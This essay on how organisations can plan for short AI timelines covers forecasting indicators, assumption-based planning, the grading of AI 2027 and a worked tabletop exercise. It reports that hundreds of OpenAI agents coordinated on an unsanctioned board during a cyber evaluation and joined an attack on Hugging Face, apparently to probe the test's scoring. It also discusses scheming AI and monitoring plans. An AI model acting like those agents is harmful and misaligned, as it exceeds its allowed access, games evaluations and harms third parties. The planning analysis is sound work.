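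The bigger difficulty for short-timeline planners is that the questions near the top describe disasters. A government would learn a great deal about AI risk from large-scale deaths, but too late for most preparations. For a short-timeline version, planners could ask whether AI will take over most AI research by the end of 2028 and look for events three to nine months away. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend writing only one or two questions per interview to save labour, which would suit an organisation short of time.

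Sceptics and worriers in the same organisation may need different questions. The superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm. A separate group of experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, gave more weight to questions about whether AI had advanced capabilities and whether anyone had aligned it. The researchers therefore calculated how much two people should expect the answer to each question to reduce their disagreement. A divided ministry could use this measure to choose indicators that both camps expect to bring them closer.

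### Starting from the plan

An organisation that already has a plan can work backwards from it to the assumptions it depends on. RAND developed this method, assumption-based planning, for US Army planners who were looking up to 30 years ahead and had found that extending current trends gave them a single future that was too likely to be wrong. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an important assumption as one whose failure would significantly change the organisation's plans. Planners then ask which events within the planning period could make it fail. A signpost is an event or threshold showing that the assumption has become weaker or stronger. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be welcome, while hedging actions prepare for its failure.

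Suppose a government plans to test every frontier model before release. The plan depends on companies handing over their models in time, and competition could easily make that assumption fail. One signpost would be a major model released less than two weeks after the government's testers received it. The government could sign access agreements now as a shaping action, and train staff to test models through ordinary customer access as a hedge.

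The same plan also assumes, perhaps without its planners ever writing it down, that the danger begins at release. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, and a company may use such a model internally for months. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, thinks hidden assumptions like this can be especially dangerous. He recommends listing every important assumption the planners can think of and showing the list to outsiders, who will often notice that an obvious one is missing.

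Dewar's evidence for the method is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the boom would continue, and he was taken aback. The market fell before the company had fully considered that the boom might end. The 1993 report acknowledged that nothing in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and proposed judging the method by whether planners were willing to use it. That is a weak test, since people can like a method that changes nothing. Still, by Dewar's account a typical application uncovers one or two important hidden assumptions, and an organisation can check whether this holds for its own plan in an afternoon.

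Dewar and colleagues also say that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from an attempt to mislead. Most indicators that people now watch for short timelines do not clearly meet both conditions.

### Indicators that ran out of scale

A list of indicators can become outdated within months. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted under human direction, came out in April 2026. One of its tables pairs five indicators with the disagreements they might help resolve. For instance, progress on unfamiliar reasoning problems bears on whether current methods can reach AGI, and the automation of AI research bears on how fast a takeoff might be. The table also lists each indicator's "current status", and by September several of these entries were out of date.

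According to the table, models remained well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The ARC-AGI-2 claim was already doubtful, because another chapter gives Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a score of roughly 85% as of 20 February. The FrontierMath claim was soon out of date. When the benchmark's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. By comparison, scores on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, took about three years to rise from GPT-3's 43% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023.

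A saturated benchmark has almost no value as an indicator, because a high score is close to certain whether timelines are short or long. Before the current benchmark saturates, a planner who wants to keep using benchmarks needs to choose a replacement and write down how likely different scores on it are under each scenario.

The entry on sensitive capabilities described models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously". In August, METR published a brief investigation of a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during a cyber evaluation, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One of the conditional-tree questions describes a similar event. It would resolve positively if, by 2050, developers had to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost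 of more than $5 million, after it had sought power by means such as hacking. OpenAI did move to contain its agents. METR's best explanation for their behaviour is that they were trying to understand the test's scoring system. Whether the attack would count depends on whether that is a way of seeking power and whether the cost exceeded $5 million.

Later evidence fit the economic entry better. The entry listed AI's effects as not yet visible in aggregate statistics, and in August 2026 McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%.

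METR's time horizon has a different defect, which is that it may not distinguish between the most capable models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Models with time horizons of 17 and 70 hours might therefore get the same reading.

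Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking longer timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times METR's 16-hour limit. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both estimated, going from 16 to 80 hours takes a little over nine months. Counting from Mythos Preview's evaluation in March 2026, AI might reach the threshold around the end of the year. METR's existing tasks could not detect this, so an organisation that relied on them alone would miss it. Longer test tasks would still not answer Naam's objection that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research.

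### What companies report about themselves

The most useful indicator for a fast takeoff is probably the share of AI research done by AI. The companies that hold this data have an interest in how it is presented. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

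Sarma and colleagues' second example of a point at which planners should revise longer timelines is when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic had passed that point in May, a month after the RAND table appeared, if the measure is the share of code, but was only about halfway there in August if the measure is the share of work that Claude leads. Whether the condition is met depends on the measure, and someone who chooses the measure after seeing the figures can get either answer.

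Outside checks are scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how much research AI leads at Anthropic, but they suggest that AI can do the engineering without producing sound findings, a difference that a single percentage may hide. METR, which is also outside the company, estimated how much Anthropic has sped up but only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration.

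Companies have reasons not to share better figures, including competition and fears about regulation and reputation, according to Sarma and colleagues. They suggest that companies agree on common measures or that governments arrange a way of sharing the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to accept evaluators embedded in the company, the news agency ANI reported. If they do, the foundation's analyst could ask those evaluators for better figures.

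Until then, the foundation should decide how to interpret silence. Its 11% for a missing confirmation covers both a low finding from an evaluator and no finding at all. Suppose it thinks silence is 30% likely in the short scenario, where a company has more to hide, and 15% likely otherwise. Silence should then raise its probability of the short scenario from 20% to 33%, while a low finding should cut it to about 4%. If the foundation treated the two alike, it would lower its probability to 11% after silence when it should raise it.

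### Triggers or trip wires

A trigger is an indicator value, chosen in advance, at which an organisation reviews its plan or takes an action. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessment, such as the multiweek projects and half-automated research. In their chapter on strategy, however, they warn against treating indicators as trip wires for automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would rather use indicators to structure continuing assessment.

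The advice is consistent if a trigger only obliges people to meet and think again. But some of the objections apply to that kind of trigger too. If people can't agree whether AI has automated half of AI research, they can't agree whether the trigger requires them to meet.

They also point out that AI has passed professional examinations, saturated hard benchmarks and gained users quickly, and that policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones. They take this as a reason for caution about trip wires, but it could just as well be an argument for them. If nobody had promised to do anything when a machine passed the bar exam, it isn't surprising that people got used to it. Because these milestones came without advance commitments, they don't show how policy would respond if such commitments existed.

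The stronger argument against automatic responses is the rate of false alarms. When an evaluator confirms the foundation's indicator, there is still a 57% chance that the short scenario is false. An action that helps only in that scenario is worth taking if its downsides are less than 43% of the benefit it would bring there. Reviewing some grants easily meets that standard, so the review can be automatic. Cancelling every long-term grant might not, so people should decide that at the time, using whatever else they have learned. An automatic response makes more sense when it uses few resources and is easy to reverse, or when there is too little warning to assemble a committee.

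The closest things to real triggers in AI are the companies' own safety frameworks, which require stronger precautions once a model shows a specified dangerous capability. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and said it would respond by limiting the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But a company can change a trigger that only it controls, and it has most reason to do so when a rival is close behind. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February the company dropped this pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor.

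Different policies also need different indicators. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models can do, even before their release, and help for workers on observed job losses and wages. RAND's economic games suggested emergency spending that starts when job losses reach a set level. This trigger has much in its favour, since a government can define job losses in advance and stop the payments later. But sudden automation could happen faster than the statistics can track, and Sarma and colleagues expect the necessary benefit systems to take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that expects AGI within two years would therefore have to start on the law before job losses began to rise.

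## How AI 2027 has been graded and revised

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of people checking a short-timeline scenario against events. Its authors have scored it twice and explained most of the changes to their forecast dates. In November 2026 they returned to expecting the main events in 2027, after more than a year of expecting them later.

The AI Futures Project published the first scoring, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. The team found 15 numerical predictions, on subjects such as computing power, test scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up research. For each, they estimated a "pace", the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

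Company valuation shows roughly how the grading works. In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at publication and at $500 billion in October, six months later, so its valuation rose at about a third of the pace in the scenario.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
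|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Averaging by category, the team got a pace between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team trusts these last two figures less because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they care more about what AI can do with it.

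The date depends heavily on how the grades are averaged. In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the story's pace, this would take 25 months and happen in May 2027, while at 58% it would take 36 months and happen in spring 2028. At 65%, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

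Two of the grades depended on the AI Futures Project's own earlier mistakes. Coding time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which coding is automated in March 2027. They advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, because that graph contained an error. AI's speed-up of software research also scored badly, mainly because the team's starting estimate was too high. METR later published a trial in which open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, and the team then lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

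### Judging the claims without numbers

For the rest of the story, the team quoted passages and commented on each, judging most to be on pace. As the story predicted, companies advertised agents that book things for you, few people used them, and coding agents took off. The team marked some successes as easy because parts of the description of how companies train AI were already true at publication.

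Other verdicts were harder to reach. The story has no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted, but that year xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team listed this as a possible counterexample, though their footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and users had provoked some of it. In grading the American race, the team gave the leader's margin without naming the company, so nobody else can check the grade, and one reader objected to the omission.

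In July 2026 the team added a note that the overall pace was more like 75%. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. The update dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the rise may come from these changes, because removing a bad result raises the average even without new developments.

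The August grading also found errors that can't be expressed as a pace of progress. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The team thinks it would probably have heard if that had happened. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff by then in the story, while *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against current AI agents. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which didn't rise at all in the survey the team had picked.

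Few outsiders have checked the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially all the events the story places by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. It called this a delay of weeks, but a month is significant over so short a period, since five months of the story took six months in reality, a pace of 83%. This outside assessment was, if anything, more favorable than the team's own in February. Naam is much more critical, finding that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. Both findings can be right if AI does well on tests and launches but poorly on messy work, in which case the team's choice of what to grade makes the scenario look more accurate than it is.

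### Which date moved, and why

The authors' dates refer to different milestones. In the table below, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and it should arrive before AGI. All dates are medians except those in the last row.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
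|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
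| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved by about two years. Comparing his January date for AGI with his August date for an automated coder would make the change look like three years.

New evidence explains only part of the shift in forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. He moved it to 2035 because of early results from a replacement model. Kokotajlo gave a more empirical reason in November 2025, saying that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

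In its April 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He had also thought an automated coder would need to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

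By a rough calculation, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling. The faster rate saves 15 months over ten doublings. Both the requirement and the rate are partly judgement. METR's next results can show that the rate was wrong, but nobody will know whether one year was the right requirement until an automated coder exists.

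In August the dates moved by six to eight months, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Comparisons with the earlier dates are also imprecise, because until August the team had not made clear whether it was allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

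### The curve in the first timelines model

The original model, in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The model gave weight to both an exponential curve, on which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

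In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal (2025) published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, mainly arguing that the model's assumed curve made its answer insensitive to the data.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 5 months, then 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. However many there are, they add up to less than 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whatever its starting length.

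| Months needed for | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes five months | 50 | 100 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 33 | 44 |

If today's AI could manage only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, its time horizon would be about a thousand times shorter, a difference of ten doublings. That would delay the exponential forecast by more than four years but the superexponential one by only 11 months. The superexponential forecast therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on how good AI is now.

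Some measurements still matter under this curve. If the first doubling took two and a half months instead of five, the times in the second row would halve. But the times also depend heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, ten doublings take 40 months, and at 15% they take 27.

A decent argument for some upward bend is that an AI that can do anything a person can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon is infinite, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. However, this gives no reason to think that the bend has already begun or that it is sharp enough to matter by 2027.

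Lifland read the critique for errors before it appeared. In reply, the team defended publishing an imperfect model because they had wanted to show the reasoning behind the scenario's dates in the time they had, and thought others could criticise and improve on it. *The practical value of flawed models* also defended using such models, although it found the curve suspicious enough to set the curve's probability to about zero when testing the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That may be fair about some of the graphs, but it doesn't justify the curve, since two curves can fit the past about equally well and give very different dates.

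The team did change the model. It had already lengthened its forecast somewhat in May 2025 after earlier feedback, and titotal accepted that a version released in June met some of the objections, but not most. By the end of the year the team had built a new model. In August 2026, 14 months after the critique, Lifland and colleagues wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that people's views on the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. This concedes much of titotal's main point. In April 2025, Lifland had also put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, in case the model was wrong.

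Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed a twofold speed-up today, a gain (the speed-up minus one) that doubles every five months, and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey would have given September 2027. Starting from a 1.04-fold speed-up, which he treats as a lower bound based on a later METR study, would have given spring 2030.

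This forecast responds to the data, but the data are poor. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue gave him about the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the team acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### The surprise of November 2026

Within three months, AI progress was outside most of the new model's forecast range, this time because it was faster. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI progress was 1.7 times its historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to such a speed-up by November. The team calculated that the speed-up was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in the August grading AI's contribution to research had been well behind the scenario.

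The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up at about two, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which puts AI's contribution at 1.7, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders can't tell which end of the range is more plausible.

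The team turned the estimate into dates in several ways. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. The team also selected the runs of its existing model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, and half of those produce the researcher by February 2027. The February date is the least reliable because it comes from the few runs that were fast enough, in a model that had just failed. It moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

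Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that people are partly catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts partly support this. His median for AGI was 2027 when the project began, moved out to the end of 2030, and then came most of the way back toward 2027. A planner who rewrote their whole plan at each revision would have abandoned short-timeline work just before the evidence for it improved.

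### What early success proves

Most of what *AI 2027* got right about 2025 would also have happened if AI were going to remain a useful tool for decades. Suppose a planner gave the story's takeoff a 20% chance and thought a year like 2025 was 60% likely if the takeoff was coming and 50% likely otherwise. After seeing 2025, she should raise the 20% to 23%. Test scores are especially ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people with longer timelines may expect the same scores as Lifland but consider them weaker evidence about how close AGI is.

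When the early steps of a scenario happen, the full scenario becomes more likely because fewer steps remain. The ten-step scenario described earlier, with each step 80% likely, started with an 11% chance of coming true in full. Once four steps have happened, that chance is 26%, though each of the remaining six is still 80% likely.

Extrapolating from a pace of 75% also assumes that the rest of the story will happen, only taking a third longer than written. Events could instead match the story until coding is automated and then diverge, because experiments still need scarce computing power or because governments step in. The grades also don't cover the AIs' goals, which determine whether the race ending kills nearly everyone. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader notes that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Lifland gave the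 goals in the story a probability of only 10–20%, and OpenAI's revenue is not evidence for or against that estimate.

The November estimate is more informative than the 2025 grades because it concerns AI speeding up AI research, the step on which the later chapters depend. If the estimate is right, that step has begun, but the speed-up may not keep growing, and gains measured on well-specified tests may not carry over to open-ended research. A security team or ministry could reasonably plan for faster AI research on this evidence, but it would need separate evidence to consider a Chinese theft or an AI that sabotages safety work more likely.

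## From the exercise to a plan

RAND's players could ask for a back channel to Beijing without saying who would set it up or how many months that would take. A plan has to include both. One way to write one is to start at the assumed date and work backwards.

Suppose a ministry assumes that transformative AI will arrive in 26 weeks, and wants a tested procedure for AI emergencies by then. The final step is a two-week rehearsal, including time to fix whatever goes wrong. Before that, three departments have to approve the text, which takes six weeks, and before that somebody has to write it, which takes four. This takes 12 weeks in total, so the writing has to begin by week 14. But emergencies may well start before AI has transformed anything, so the ministry might want the procedure eight weeks earlier, in which case the writing has to begin by week 6.

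Under the lead-time test, an action belongs in a short-timeline plan only if it can take effect before it is needed. A law that takes 18 months to come into force would be too late if transformative AI arrived in six months.

Lead times are guesses, and their uncertainty compounds like that of the steps in a scenario. If writing, approval and rehearsal each have an 80% chance of finishing on schedule, all three will finish on schedule only about half the time. Lead times can also shrink in a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. A planner can therefore split the law with the 18-month lead time into drafting, which takes weeks and can start now, and passage, which depends on politicians suddenly wanting it.

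### Robust, timeline-contingent or too slow

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. For governments, robust investments, which depend little on timelines, include deep technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent strategies include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if advanced AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't.

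Their classification lacks a category for actions that take too long, which a short-timeline planner needs. Technical expertise would help a government whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050, but a government that needs two years to hire experts won't have them in six months. Sarma and colleagues concede a similar point, writing that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. Adding the lead-time test gives four cases.

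| | Also worth having if AI comes late | Wasted if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect in time | Robust: start now | Timeline-contingent: start if the short scenario is likely enough |
| Takes effect too late | Too slow for this plan: judge it against later dates | Drop it |

An action that is too slow for the six-month world may still be a good idea. The invented forecast near the start gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028. If a ministry began work in January 2027 on a law that takes 18 months to bring into force, the law would take effect in mid-2028, when there would be about a 20% chance that AGI had already arrived. The law would be in time in the other 80% of cases, so cancelling it because of one exercise would be a mistake.

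### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. The institute, its staff, the events and all the numbers are invented.

A policy institute with 20 staff spends a morning working from the premise that transformative AI will arrive in 26 weeks. The director hands out a one-page scenario. In it, a leading AI company already has systems that do nearly all of its research, and in 26 weeks similar systems will be on sale and do most office work better and more cheaply than people. Laws, governments and the institute's budget are the same as today, and nobody has agreed to a pause. The scenario doesn't specify whether the systems are safe.

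| Role | People | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's managers | 5 | Play themselves and decide what the institute does |
| Government | 4 | Play a minister's adviser, a security official, a finance official and a lawyer |
| AI company | 3 | Play the chief executive, the head of safety and a lobbyist |
| Outsiders | 3 | Play the institute's main funder, a journalist and a foreign diplomat |
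| Sceptic | 1 | Argues that the premise is false and lists what the institute would waste |
| Lead-time checker | 1 | Asks how long each proposed action takes and who has done it before |
| Facilitator | 1 | Presents the injects and rules on outcomes |
| Notetakers | 2 | Record decisions, and anything players wished they had |

The sceptic and the lead-time checker are there because of a weakness in RAND's games, where players can request things without paying for them.

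| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Read the premise and ask questions |
| 9:20 | Everyone privately writes down how likely the premise is and three things they would do on Monday |
| 9:30 | First inject |
| 10:10 | Second inject |
| 10:55 | Break |
| 11:10 | Third inject |
| 11:45 | Debrief |
| 12:20 | Work backwards from week 26 and fill in the table of actions |
| 13:00 | Finish |

The injects are as follows.

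1. **Week 2.** The minister's adviser phones. The company has privately told the government that its systems now do most of its research. Is that true, and could the institute send two pages by tomorrow morning?
2. **Week 10.** An AI agent knocks out card payments for two days. The minister will sign an emergency order on Friday and has promised a full law, which would come into force in 18 months. She wants help with both, but the institute has enough people for only one.
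3. **Week 16.** Outside evaluators report that the company's systems lead about a quarter of its research, not most of it. The company disputes the finding.

The evaluators' report is evidence against the premise. By week 16, the managers may have moved half the staff to emergency work, and this inject requires them to say what they could undo. They would never face that problem if every surprise in the exercise confirmed the premise.

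In the debrief, the facilitator asks:

- Which decision came too late, and what would have let us make it earlier?
- What did we want that nobody could give us?
- Which of our ideas can't be finished in 26 weeks?
- What would we regret having done if AI looks much the same in two years?
- Where did the outcome depend on the facilitator's ruling and not on us?
- What can one of us start on Monday without asking anyone?

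In this session, nobody at the institute could judge the company's claim, and the managers needed three days to find someone who could. When the payments failed, they chose the emergency order over the law but had no draft to send. They then filled in the table.

| Action | Class | Owner | Lead time | Trigger | Cost if the premise is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up eight outside experts who will assess a technical claim within a day | Robust | Head of research | 3 weeks | None, start now | 4 staff-weeks, and the list stays useful |
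| Draft an emergency order and have a lawyer check it | Robust | Legal researcher | 8 weeks | None, start now | 10 staff-weeks, though an ordinary cyberattack might call for the same draft |
| Practise a working day without cloud services | Robust | Operations manager | 2 weeks | None, start now | At most 4 staff-weeks |
| Move six researchers from long reports to rapid briefings for ten weeks | Timeline-contingent | Director | 2 weeks | An outside evaluator confirms that AI leads at least half of one company's research | 60 staff-weeks, and two reports come out late |
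| Spend £200,000 of reserves on temporary staff | Timeline-contingent | Finance manager | 6 weeks | The same confirmation, followed by a trustees' vote | £200,000, none of it recoverable |
| Lead the consultation on the new law | Too slow | Head of policy | 18 months | Decide on its merits for later dates | Not part of this plan |
| Place technical fellows in ministries | Too slow | Deputy director | 24 months | Decide on its merits for later dates | Not part of this plan |

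The three robust actions take at most 18 of the 520 staff-weeks the institute has before the assumed date, or about 3.5%. The sceptic and the most worried participant can both approve them, so the institute can begin without settling how likely the premise is. It needs to debate that only when deciding on the 60 staff-weeks and the £200,000.

The actions that are too slow may include parts that can be done sooner. A fellowship programme takes two years to build, but a ministry might borrow one researcher next month. The consultation takes too long, but its first few weeks of drafting could produce clauses for the emergency order.

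Each owner needs enough authority to act. Sarma and colleagues observe that ad hoc efforts rarely produce plans informed by forecasts, and that such plans will probably need direction from senior people. The institute's director could ask for the expert list four weeks after the exercise, when it should be ready.

### Plans for AI companies, and one for governments

Published plans for short timelines have mostly been about what AI companies should do. In his 2022 nearcast, Karnofsky asked how his imaginary company, Magma, should spend the six months to two years before a rival caught up. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, judged in January 2025 that this and similar lists were not enough given the stakes, though he acknowledged that nobody had meant them as complete plans.

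In his own post, "What's the short timeline plan?", Hobbhahn imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his advice, as long as this delays it by no more than three months. He assumes that nobody will stop racing and that alignment research will produce no major breakthrough in time. He sets two minimum aims. Nobody should be able to steal the company's most capable models, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research should not be scheming (secretly working against its developers). He hopes that a company that achieved both could use this AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and so make its successors safe.

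He divides the work into two layers. The first is work he considers indispensable: keeping an AI's written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring what it does, building safeguards that hold even if it tries to get around them, studying scheming, testing for dangerous abilities, and improving security. The second would also reduce risk substantially, but he would postpone it if he had to choose.

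Security shows how hard the lead-time test can be to pass. Hobbhahn thought companies probably couldn't implement every measure recommended for the highest level of protection within two or three years. He also suspected that some defences a company will want once AI automates its research take a few years to develop but don't feel urgent until then. By the August 2026 grading of *AI 2027*, more than a year and a half later, two of the leading companies still weren't secure against current AI agents.

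One commenter objected to calling the whole first layer indispensable. He thought that if the first AI to speed up alignment research reasons readably and honestly, and people monitor that reasoning, it is very unlikely to be scheming successfully, even without the other safeguards. Hobbhahn replied that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out a safeguard creates more risk than he thinks humanity should accept. The distinction matters to a company with three months because it can prioritize among partial reductions in risk, but not among absolute necessities.

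Another commenter pointed out that the plan leaves almost everything to the companies because it assumes that governments won't react in time. A plan based on the opposite worry, that technical tools won't be enough, would try to get the US government to oversee AI development much more closely, restrain the race and improve security. The commenter thought Washington's response was very uncertain and gave the Patriot Act as an example of how quickly its interest can grow. Hobbhahn said he would like to see someone write that plan.

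A company can change how it monitors its own models this month, while a government may need a new law to require that change. That favours Hobbhahn's approach if advanced AI is months away. But his plan relies on companies being willing to follow it, whereas a government's plan can also cover those that aren't.

### Writing the story in which the policy works

Scenario scrutiny, a method from the AI Futures Project, works for both kinds of proposal. To test a policy, the writer tells a story in which it succeeds, asking after each event what happens next. At every stage, the writer also checks whether each government and company is doing what best serves its interests. If one isn't, the story has to explain why.

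*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives several examples of proposals that run into problems when tested against a scenario. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to say what America would do with a year's lead, such as sabotage China's programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the growth. Someone who wants to retrain displaced workers has to name jobs that an AGI couldn't also do. Someone who wants to make AI companies liable for harm has to explain how that helps in a world like *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain doubts its newest system but has a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability might still be worthwhile if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, and the exercise at least makes people say which danger they have in mind.

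The team caught one of its errors this way. In its story, it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI reached superhuman coding, then realised that a sound agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology. Writers of a dated story have to decide when the equipment will be ready, which they can overlook when arguing for a treaty in the abstract.

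A one-page scenario is enough to test a small policy. Suppose the institute in the worked example writes one about its emergency order. In the scenario, the minister signs the order on a Friday evening, and it requires the AI company to shut down the agent. But the agent is running on computers rented from two other firms, one of them abroad, and the official who has the engineers' phone numbers has gone home. The institute now knows that its draft order has to cover cloud providers and that someone should collect those numbers beforehand.

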